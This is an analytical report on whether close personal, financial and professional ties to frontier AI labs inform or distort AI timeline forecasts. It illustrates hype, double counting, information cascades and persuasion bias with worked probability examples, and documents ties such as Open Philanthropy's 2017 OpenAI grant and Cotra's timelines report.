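# Do close ties to frontier AI labs inform or distort independent AI timeline forecasts?

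## Independent forecasters, frontier labs and the question of distance

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability. A forecaster might give a 10% chance that the capability exists by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. The forecaster's median date is then 2035. A median alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, and the 10% and 90% dates can be decades apart.

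Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a narrative scenario of very fast progress, opens by noting that the chief executives of all three had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) within five years. Independent forecasters, in this report, are people who publish timelines without working for a lab. Some of the most widely read also give early dates, and many live near the labs, work with them or once worked for them. Forecasters recruited from further afield tend to expect slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of the lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. People close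 to the labs may know something that others don't, or they may have picked up the labs' optimism and urgency.

### Who publishes timelines

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among its inputs, along with trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback. Its title misled many readers, because 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year at the time of publication, and their medians were somewhat later.

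METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests AI systems and produces the most quoted measure in the field, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human, not the model. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 6 minutes.

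The research organisation Epoch AI builds quantitative models of AI progress. One of them, the Direct Approach, had a median of 2036 for transformative AI on its default inputs, though *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* cautions that those inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent the staff's overall view. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, commissioned an earlier model of the same family from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. Scott Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that Cotra estimated when someone could afford the computing power to train a system on the scale of the human brain. Her median was 2052 in 2020 and 2040 two years later.

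Metaculus is a public forecasting site that gives more weight to users with better records. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues described, which puts the same questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters. "Superforecaster" is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for someone organisers picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

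The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Superforecasters are typically people who average something like 0.15 over two hundred questions on elections and prices while the rest of the field averages 0.22, but no one has a Brier score for the arrival of AGI.

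### How far apart the dates are

The AI Futures Project has shortened its timelines fastest. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and an August update made the group's dates slightly earlier again. On 5 November, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that all of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" likely in 2027. Eli Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030, according to a statement that AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey of April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gave later dates.

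| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Median 2027 |
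| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI: outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
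| Experts, same survey | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Different definitions explain part of this spread. An automated coder takes over one occupation inside one company. The panel's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every desk job, at a tolerable price, in a product on the market. The institute also asked when more than half of its panelists would agree that such a system exists, which may be some years after it first does. Wording alone can shift a median by decades. Alexander describes a 2016 survey of AI researchers in which Katja Grace asked about human-level AI in two ways that she regarded as equivalent. The median answer was 2061 when the question was about "every task" and 2138 when it was about "all occupations".

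Both headline figures also rest on conditions that make them earlier than the forecasters' unconditional dates would be. The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For a single forecaster with those numbers, the unconditional median would fall where the conditional curve reaches 62.5% (since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), between 2050 and the 75% point at 2065. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

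Still, differing definitions do not fully explain the disagreement. The closest match in the table is between top-expert-dominating AI and the panel's AGI. Top-expert-dominating AI is the harder standard on skill, although it has no price limit. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the median expert's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a 25% chance by that year, times 0.8). The panel answered half a year before METR's report, and that timing may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

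People without close ties to the labs also forecast early dates. The institute also asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, using the same definition for everyone. The median expert answered 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters, who earned that title through accurate forecasts rather than work in AI, gave the earliest date, 2028.

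### Four explanations for shorter dates near the labs

Suppose people with ties to frontier labs generally give earlier dates than people without them. This could happen in at least four ways.

Close ties can give forecasters private information about AI progress that the public does not yet have. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most research happens within the labs, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is going (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's investigation is the clearest recent example. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*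 Outside readers had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Information from inside a lab may support a longer timeline. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. He finds that the systems handle far shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmark trends imply, and he thinks the gap is widening. If close ties affected forecasts only by giving forecasters private information, those ties should sometimes lengthen timelines.

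The rival explanation critics usually have in mind is hype, meaning expressed confidence in fast progress that goes beyond the speaker's evidence. A researcher who works long hours on a system and believes in it can pass on hype over dinner in good faith. Gary Marcus takes a harsher view. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he called material like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies that need investors to believe AGI is imminent. Marcus wrote this in November 2025, when Kokotajlo's dates had been moving later, which he took as vindication. The group's dates have since moved earlier again. That doesn't refute Marcus, since a forecaster can move back towards the labs' view for bad reasons as easily as for good ones.

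Information can be told from hype by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a lab employee tells a friend that the next model will be a big step forward. If it is, the employee would say so with probability 0.9. If it isn't, enthusiasm might still produce the same remark with probability 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, so a listener who started at even odds should move only to 60%. A more cautious employee might be equally likely to say so if it were true, but only 10% likely if it were false. The ratio would then be 9, and the listener should move to 90%. Hype misleads listeners when they give the enthusiastic employee's remark as much weight as the cautious one's.

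The same test applies to forecasters who change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks named forecasters and finds that only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. Such a shift is about as probable if the forecasters separately judged the same good evidence as if they copied one another, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the shift gives us almost no evidence about which happened.

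Selection alone can explain why people near the labs have shorter timelines. If ten people expect AGI around 2030 and ten expect it around 2050, the first ten have a much stronger reason to apply to a lab, or to move to the Bay Area and work on AI risk. If they do and the others don't, then a few years later the people near the labs will expect AGI twenty years earlier than the rest, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

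The remaining possibility is that people near the labs pay closer attention to evidence that anyone could read. Kokotajlo once described his own case this way. In a comment that Alexander quotes, he wrote that starting a job at OpenAI had shortened his timelines, mostly because he thought the question through again and not because of what he learned on the job. His comment is limited evidence, because people are unreliable about what changed their minds and an employee could hardly reveal that confidential information had influenced him.

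There is better evidence that distant experts can be inattentive. When Grace repeated her survey in 2022, the researchers, who had published at the leading conferences, gave a median date of 2027 for an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker. Alexander's judges held that AI had reached this milestone in 2019. The researchers also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met them three months after the survey. 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, points out that a specialist in one type of algorithm need not be good at judging trends across the whole field. A late date from someone far from the labs may therefore reflect either sober judgment or a failure to look at the evidence.

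All four explanations can apply to a single event. The forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's report appeared to be responding to newly released private information. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks most of it was already public. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier, and people inside the labs had been "shouting from the rooftops". But he concedes that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed, and that the unreleased models rule this out. So an outsider could have learned much of this by following public sources, but would have needed access to private information for the rest.

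A single number can mix evidence from inside and outside the labs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple method for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. It subtracts 1 from the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, then assumes that the remainder doubles at a fixed interval until the factor reaches 20, Kokotajlo's guess at what the milestone requires. He set the present factor at 2, drawing on a METR study that had found 1.04 to 1.2 (probably an underestimate), an internal Anthropic survey in which staff put it at 4 on average, and a researcher's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research as a whole. He chose a doubling time of 5 months. The staff surveys suggested about 3.5, but he deferred in part to two colleagues who thought growth was slower.

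With his inputs, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. Using the staff's own figures, a factor of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, shortens the wait to about nine months. Starting from the top of METR's range, 1.2, with his 5-month doubling time lengthens it to 33 months. The forecast can therefore shift by two years depending on how far one trusts what Anthropic's employees report about themselves. Kokotajlo accepts that they probably overestimate, but says this matters little for the trend unless the bias has been growing. That is fair, but the two surveys he compares did not measure quite the same thing. The earlier figure was a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean.

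## How closeness could pass on information, and how it could pass on error

Kokotajlo's August forecast combined an outside study, a staff survey and one researcher's private estimate. Anyone who forecasts from near the labs does the same with less formal evidence, such as remarks at dinner, posts by employees and the dates that respected colleagues give. To combine these reports correctly, a forecaster has to know how likely each speaker was to say the same thing even if it were false, and whether several speakers got it from the same source. Honest, careful people can still go badly wrong if they misjudge either.

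### Counting one report several times

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that a lab has found a much faster way to train models. A friend at the lab then hints that it has. The forecaster judges that the friend would be twice as likely to drop this hint if the breakthrough were real as if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 3 by 2 gives odds of 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%.

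Over the next week, two more people mention the same breakthrough. If each had found out separately, and their evidence was as good as the friend's, the odds would double twice more, to 8 to 3, or 73%. But if both heard it from that friend, they would have repeated the rumour whether or not it was true. Their reports would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should stay at 40%. A forecaster who never asks where the two people heard it ends up at 73%, and is more than 99% sure by the tenth telling.

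In practice, reports often overlap only partly. Suppose an independent informant would give the hint 80% of the time if the breakthrough were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, and there is a 50% chance that the second speaker is only repeating the first. The probability that the second speaker gives the hint is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the breakthrough is real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.3, so the forecaster should move from 40% to 46%, rather than to the 57% that full independence would justify.

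Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people around AI safety might be updating on one another's timelines as if these were independent, when they all traced back to the same ten or so people (the number was illustrative). Many could give a date when asked, but few had worked one out for themselves, and they rarely explained how they had arrived at it. Clarke had no data on this yet, and launched a survey of deference alongside the essay to collect some.

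Clarke expected the harm to be mainly overconfidence. People who keep hearing the same view may conclude that the community has more or less settled the question. Friends who talk mostly to each other may also converge on a date for no good reason. He proposed that people say whose view they are repeating. For example, someone might admit that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but didn't check its assumptions.

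A commenter under the essay recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected a certain AI capability soon. They answered that smart people they trusted expected it. When the commenter pressed a couple of them, the prediction traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who turned out to be right about a year later. This is only an anecdote, and it lacks the most important detail, because the commenter had forgotten what the capability was. Still, it shows how a chain of friends can carry real information out of a lab while making one person's forecast look like a dozen independent ones.

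Asking people for their reasons helps less than one might hope. Another commenter pointed out that someone who hears "AI is N years away because of X, Y and Z" may believe they are weighing X, Y and Z when they are really responding to the speaker's confidence. Listeners also hear a skewed selection of arguments, because people pass on the persuasive ones and may not mention good counterarguments they know.

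Formal rules for learning from other people's probabilities can also count the same evidence twice. One commenter suggested that a listener with no evidence of their own should multiply their prior odds by the speaker's odds. If the listener starts at even odds and two friends each say 70%, the rule gives 84%. That is reasonable if the friends studied different evidence, but too high if they read the same post.

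Listeners who distrust a critic such as Marcus may also react to his doubts about deep learning by expecting AGI even sooner. That would be sound only if Marcus were more likely to voice doubts when AGI is near than when it is far off, which is hard to believe. If they consider his doubts uninformative, they should assign them a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave their forecast unchanged.

### Cascades

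Clarke worried about people who forget that others are copying. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a group can go wrong even if everyone remembers that others are copying and reasons perfectly.

In their model, people stand in a queue and decide one by one whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees what everyone ahead chose but not their signals. The first person follows their signal. The second does the same if their signal agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two both adopt, the third adopts too, even with a signal against it, because two choices outweigh one signal. The others therefore can't learn anything about the third person's signal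 from that choice, so the fourth person and everyone after are in the same position as the third, which is called an information cascade.

The queue settles on the right choice with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which is 81% when p = 0.75. One person acting alone would be right 75% of the time, so a queue of thousands adds only six percentage points. Three people who showed each other their signals and took a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. With weaker signals, at p = 0.6, the queue settles on the wrong choice 37% of the time.

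Suppose forty friends decide, one after another, whether to plan their careers around AGI before 2030. Each has read some papers and heard some gossip. If the first two say yes, the others may follow even when their own evidence points the other way. An outsider would then see forty thoughtful people who agree, even though their agreement reflects only about two people's evidence.

A group can become less accurate when a slightly better-informed person speaks first. Suppose people answer in turn, and the first person's signal is right 76% of the time while everyone else's is right 75% of the time. The second person does best to copy the first, and so does everyone after them, so the whole queue is right 76% of the time. If the first person's signal is instead right 74% of the time, the second person trusts their own signal, later people have two signals to learn from, and in the long run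 the queue is right about 86% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved the general version of this result. If a forecaster's lab ties give them a small advantage that everyone knows about, and they publish first, the group can end up less accurate than if no one had an advantage.

The model depends on people seeing each other's choices but not their reasons. Published forecasts usually come with reasons, and a probability reveals more than a yes or no. Someone who moves from 40% to 46% shows readers roughly how strong their new evidence was. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a group generally converges on the right one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes learning from others as something that can pool information efficiently or block it completely. Cascades are therefore a bigger danger when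 people copy coarse signals, such as who joined a lab, signed a letter or "has short timelines", than when they read each other's full forecasts.

Cascades can also make forecasts later. Someone whose own model points to 2030 may say 2045 because respectable people do. One forecaster asked readers for their own view, and then for their view after taking other people's into account. Their own views were notably earlier, though readers who answer such polls are hardly a random sample.

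A cascade rests on a few early signals, however many people have joined it, so a little public information can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasionally giving everybody one extra signal. With p = 0.75, the chance that the thousandth person is in the right cascade rises from 81% to 86% if this happens once per thousand people on average, and to 98% if it happens ten times. Regular publication by labs could therefore correct much of the error caused by copying. Minor news could also lead many forecasters to change their dates within a few days.

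### Persuasion bias

Forecasters talk to the same people for years, and each conversation repeats some of what was said in earlier ones. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modelled people who don't allow for this repetition. In their model, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

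*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) gives an example with four people, here called Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan. Each starts with an equally good estimate of some number. In every round, each averages their current estimate with those of the people they listen to.

- Ann listens only to Dan.
- Ben listens to Ann and Cara.
- Cara listens to all the others.
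- Dan listens to Ann and Cara.

Since their evidence is equally good, each person's first estimate should count for 25% of the final answer. Instead, Ann's counts for 38%, Ben's for 7%, Cara's for 19% and Dan's for 36%. Cara and Dan each have two listeners, but Dan has almost twice Cara's influence because one of his listeners is Ann, and everyone listens to Ann.

Suppose the group is estimating how many years remain until AGI. If Ann's evidence points to 5 years and everyone else's points to 20, a fair average is about 16, but the group settles on 14. If Ben has the evidence for 5 years instead, the group settles on 19. The group has the same evidence in both cases, but its answers differ by more than four years because of who talks to whom.

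If people with lab ties tend to be in Ann's position, heard by many and listening to few, the group will give their evidence extra weight. Ann's 38% would be the right weight if her evidence were about 1.8 times as informative as each of the others', but she gets that weight from her position, however informative her evidence is.

Brandts and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory. Participants in groups of four each received a noisy signal about a hidden number, exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds, and earned more the closer their estimates were. They could see a diagram of the network throughout, and each group played four times with new numbers. When the four were arranged in a circle and each exchanged estimates with two neighbours, their answers moved towards equal weights. In Ann's network, their answers moved towards the lopsided weights that the model predicts, and the match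 grew closer with experience, so participants did not learn to discount repetition with practice.

*Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), an earlier experiment, pointed to a somewhat different mechanism, in which people gain influence by listening to many others as well as by having many listeners. If so, interviewing dozens of lab employees would itself make a forecaster more influential. But when Brandts and colleagues reran that network with new participants, their results again fitted the simpler model. Both teams found that position in the network matters, but neither studied expert forecasters or a question that stays open for years. The experiments therefore show that people make this mistake in an easy case, but not how large the mistake is for AI timelines.

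Close-knit groups can also get stuck on a wrong view if members pass on only a yes or a no. Suppose everyone in a group has seven contacts inside it and five outside, and each person adopts whatever view most of their contacts hold. Once the whole group agrees, the seven inside contacts will always outvote the five outside, even if all the outsiders are right. A group house or a small research office could come close to this, whether the shared forecast is early or late.

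### Selective leaks

Even a single first-hand report can mislead a listener who misjudges the speaker. Suppose that lab staff, like the enthusiastic employee described earlier, sound excited 90% of the time after a breakthrough and 60% of the time without one. A forecaster who initially puts the chance of a breakthrough at 25% should raise it only to 33% after hearing an excited report. A forecaster who thinks staff sound excited only 10% of the time without a breakthrough would raise it to 75%.

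Being close to the employee could help here. A friend of many years has watched them get excited about projects that came to nothing, and so has some idea that the true figure is 60% and not 10%. A stranger reading the employee's posts doesn't have that history. But people tend to think well of their friends' judgment, and may remember the successes better than the false alarms.

In this example, a flat mood is stronger evidence than an excited one. Staff fail to sound excited 10% of the time after a breakthrough and 40% of the time without one, a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which should lower the forecaster's probability of a breakthrough from 25% to 8%. But people don't repost a flat mood, so distant listeners hear only the excited remarks, which are weak evidence, while someone who has dinner with lab staff every week also hears the subdued ones.

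Secrecy could make excitement among lab staff evidence against a breakthrough. If managers tell staff to keep quiet about real breakthroughs, staff might sound excited 30% of the time when there is one and 60% of the time when there isn't. A forecaster who gave a breakthrough a 25% chance should then lower it to 14% after hearing excited staff.

Selection can also make accurate reports weaker evidence. Suppose a lab runs ten experiments a month, and each has a 10% chance of a striking result in an ordinary month and a 20% chance after a real advance. A striking result from one experiment picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 2. But an employee will talk about the best of the ten results. The chance that at least one is striking is 65% in an ordinary month and 89% after an advance, so the ratio is only about 1.4. A listener who started with a 25% credence in an advance should therefore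 move to 31%, rather than the 40% that a randomly picked result would justify.

### What early news is worth

Even perfectly reliable private information changes a forecast by only a limited amount, which can be calculated. A forecaster might expect a milestone when time horizons reach a certain length, and think that horizons double every four months. If the forecaster learns that an unreleased model has twice the expected time horizon, progress is one doubling ahead of schedule, so the expected date moves four months earlier. A model with four times the expected horizon would move it eight months earlier.

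News about the rate of progress matters far more to a forecast than a look at one unreleased model. Suppose ten doublings remain, enough to go from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of about eight working years. That takes 70 months at seven months per doubling and 40 months at four, so switching from one rate to the other moves the forecast date by 30 months. METR's finding about Anthropic concerned a rate, so it could reasonably have the larger effect.

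Forecasters can easily confuse a one-off jump with a change in the rate of progress. The forecaster in the earlier example expects a doubling every four months and has ten to go, then learns that the lab's horizon has quadrupled in the past four months instead of doubling. If this was a one-off jump, nine doublings remain at four months each, and the date moves four months closer. If horizons now double every two months, nine doublings take only 18 months, and the date moves 22 months closer. One observation can't show which is right. A forecaster surrounded by people who believe progress is accelerating may be inclined to choose the second reading, and the 18-month difference between the two dates then comes from those people's beliefs rather than from evidence.

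The earlier mistakes can also be expressed in months. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that horizons double every four months and a 75% chance that they double every seven, with ten doublings left. The average wait is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 70 = 62.5 months. The forecaster then receives news that favours the four-month figure.

| How the forecaster treats the news | Chance of the four-month figure | Average wait | Date moves closer by |
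|---|---|---|---|
| One excited remark, correctly discounted (ratio 1.5) | 33% | 60 months | 2.5 months |
| One rumour (ratio 2) | 40% | 58 months | 4.5 months |
| The same rumour, counted three times | 73% | 48 months | 14 months |
| One excited remark, taken as rare (ratio 9) | 75% | 47.5 months | 15 months |

In these examples, a forecaster who mishandles the evidence moves the date three to six times as far as the evidence justifies. A real secret and a badly handled rumour can therefore shift a forecast by similar amounts, so it is hard to tell from the size of a revision which of them caused it.

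Knowledge of a hidden model can't explain very large gaps between forecasts. If one forecaster expects AGI twenty years before another and both accept a four-month doubling time, the hidden model would have to be sixty doublings ahead of the public ones to account for the gap, and no lab is hiding anything like that. Forecasters who disagree by decades must disagree about whether the trend will continue, or about what a long time horizon would let a system do outside the benchmark. Private information can bear on those questions, but seeing the next model early wouldn't settle either of them.

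### Incentives and secrecy

This section has so far assumed that speakers are honest. In 2019, a critic in AI safety circles argued that money and secrecy were distorting what people said about AI, and called short timelines a scam.

The critic began with funding, arguing that people who run AI projects raise more money if they promise results soon. Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that scientists would simulate a human brain within ten years. They never did, but his Human Brain Project received about €1.3 billion from the European Union. Fear of rivals can also increase funding, as the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union did for American nuclear weapons. The critic saw the same pattern in the claim that a responsible group must build AGI before an irresponsible one does.

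The critic also thought that the field's norms about criticism protected forecasts of early AGI. When Marcus argued that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, couldn't reason, some researchers replied that everyone knew this already, or that he should propose something better. If people may criticise the current route to AGI only when they have an alternative, every permitted criticism will include a reason to expect AGI. One of the researchers quoted, Zachary Lipton, answered that the quotation lacked context and that he was more sceptical about AGI than Marcus was. So at least some of the researchers who were impatient with Marcus were not defending an early forecast.

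The part of the argument about secrecy is stronger. The critic described an organisation that expected AGI within twenty years, kept many of its reasons secret, and said that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. An organisation with poor reasons would be about as likely to say this as one with excellent reasons, so the statement gives outsiders little evidence of how good the reasons are.

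Forecasters can still have good reason to stay silent. Physicists who saw early on that an atomic bomb was possible had reason not to discuss it, and someone in that position may not even be able to say why they are staying silent. One participant in the discussion that followed proposed a compromise in which forecasters publish their probability distribution and state what share of it rests on reasons they are withholding. Outsiders still couldn't check those reasons, but they would know how much they were taking on trust.

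Other commenters questioned whether the incentives favoured early dates. Several of the most famous AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, were then saying that human-level AI was far off. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, had reason to fear hype, and late dates sounded more scientific. A company could also attract investors without alarming anyone by saying that AGI was remote but that narrow applications would be enormously profitable. One commenter added that most of the people they knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, but nonprofits that advise on a danger also gain when people believe in it.

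A more basic objection was that one can list biases for any view. The critic replied that nobody could write an equally convincing essay about late timelines, and that the model could include the pressures towards late dates too. But nobody in the exchange measured the pressures on either side, and a list of pressures that exist isn't enough to tell which way they point on balance.

Proof that an executive is biased would justify ignoring their claim that AGI is near, but the word "scam" suggests that the claim is false. If the executive would make the claim whatever the evidence, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a listener who gave near-term AGI a 25% chance beforehand should stay at 25%. To go lower, the listener would need evidence that AGI is further away, and the executive's motives are not evidence of that.

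Six years later, a commenter returned to the discussion and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. The commenter wrote that, whatever the boosters' incentives, they had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI, although "AGI" may have been the wrong word. This counts against the view that early dates were only salesmanship. It doesn't show that the boosters had good evidence, since someone who always predicts rapid progress will look wise whenever progress is rapid. The critic had also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, a period that doesn't end until 2029.

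### What each explanation predicts

Double counting and cascades can amplify a true report as easily as a false one, so finding them in a group would not show why the group forecasts early dates. But the four explanations for earlier dates among forecasters close to the labs have different implications.

| Explanation | Direction of the effect | When a forecaster's dates change | What happens when a lab publishes what it knew | Accuracy once forecasts come due |
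|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Earlier or later, depending on the news | Soon after gaining access to new facts | Outsiders move towards the dates of people with ties | People with ties do better, mostly on questions about the next year or so |
| Hype | Almost always earlier | Gradually, with more time among enthusiastic staff | The facts fall short of what people with ties expected | People with ties predict events too early |
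| Selection | Earlier, if people with early dates are keener to join | Before the tie forms, with little change afterwards | No particular convergence | Depends on whether the belief that drew people in was right |
| Closer attention to public evidence | Wherever the public evidence points | When the forecaster starts studying the question, with or without a tie | Little change among those already paying attention | Attentive outsiders do as well as people with ties |

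## The recorded ties: homes, families, jobs, money and access

To test these predictions, we need to know which forecasters have ties to a lab and when each tie began. Nobody keeps a register, and the public record consists of grant pages, staff biographies, forum comments and interviews. Most of it comes from the people concerned, who chose what to include. The most detailed disclosure dates from 2017.

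### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained in March of that year why it had recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board. In a short note on relationships, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The couple married later that year, and in 2021 the Amodeis co-founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president.

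Open Philanthropy saw contact with OpenAI as the main benefit of the grant, ahead of anything OpenAI would do with the money. Karnofsky planned to go to OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. Open Philanthropy hoped to understand AI research better and get to know leading researchers, and it thought existing friendships would help the two organisations talk. It also found events more than ten years away very hard to predict, so it wanted to be close enough to OpenAI to understand developments and react to them.

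The grant also shows how close ties can lead to double counting. Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined top talent, leading research and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It based this judgment largely on the views of its technical advisors, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. The judgment has held up well, but anyone who treated it as independent confirmation of OpenAI's view of itself would have counted some of the same people's opinions twice. Open Philanthropy thought a third company, Vicarious, might also belong on the list, but wasn't confident because Vicarious published much less about its work.

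These ties did not lead Open Philanthropy to publish an early date. The grant page describes transformative AI within 20 years (by 2037) as "sooner than expected". This official position may not match what the housemates believed, but it fits poorly with the idea that living with lab researchers quickly produces short timelines. Open Philanthropy also planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed its own thinking. A published answer would have been unusually good evidence on this report's question, but the planned reviews were informal.

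### What stopped being public

Five months later, Open Philanthropy largely stopped publishing such notes and removed most of the old ones from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It said it made the change because some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few notes that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed in order to understand a grant. Staff must still tell the people who approve grants about any relationship that might matter.

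Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy for years, described its broader retreat from openness in an interview with 80,000 Hours. It had once intended to explain publicly why it turned applicants down, and had published a post about the strengths and weaknesses of its first two programme officers as candidates, but it gave up both practices. Later it had opponents looking for ways to embarrass it, and she thought it had to be more careful than the groups it funded because many projects depended on its money.

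These reasons are understandable, but undisclosed ties make it harder to compare forecasters with and without ties. Suppose 40 out of 100 forecasters have ties to a lab, and those 40 give dates ten years earlier on average. If only 20 of them disclose this, the other 20 will be counted among 80 apparent independents. That group's average date will then be 2.5 years earlier than the average for forecasters who have no ties, and the measured gap will be 7.5 years instead of ten. People who disclose their ties also attract more suspicion than people who say nothing. Karnofsky's ties are among the best known in the field largely because he and his organisation published them.

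### Cotra's report on timelines

Karnofsky also prompted much of Open Philanthropy's research on timelines. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that he drove a lot of her work, because he wanted to know when transformative AI would arrive and how fast it would take off. She thought that if someone else had led the organisation, it would probably have paid an outside institute to study such questions.

Cotra's 2020 report was the best-known result. Alexander wrote in his review of it, excerpted on the *Ajeya Cotra* page of an unofficial archive of his blog, that Christiano assisted her and was her fiancé. They later married. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its language model alignment team. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the research, sat on OpenAI's board, and his wife worked there.

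Few forecasts could have closer ties to a lab than Cotra's report. Yet it gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and its median, 2052, now looks late even to her. She might have chosen a later or earlier date without these people around her, but there is no way to find out. The report did lay out its reasoning over 169 pages, so readers could check its assumptions about computing power without trusting the people who had helped.

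Cotra later led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety. While she held that role, Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* listed her as a board member of Redwood, an AI safety research group. She now assesses the risk of losing control of advanced AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and became independent in December 2023. Open Philanthropy lists grants of $265,000 and $1.25 million to ARC. An opinion shared by Open Philanthropy, ARC and METR may therefore come from a single source.

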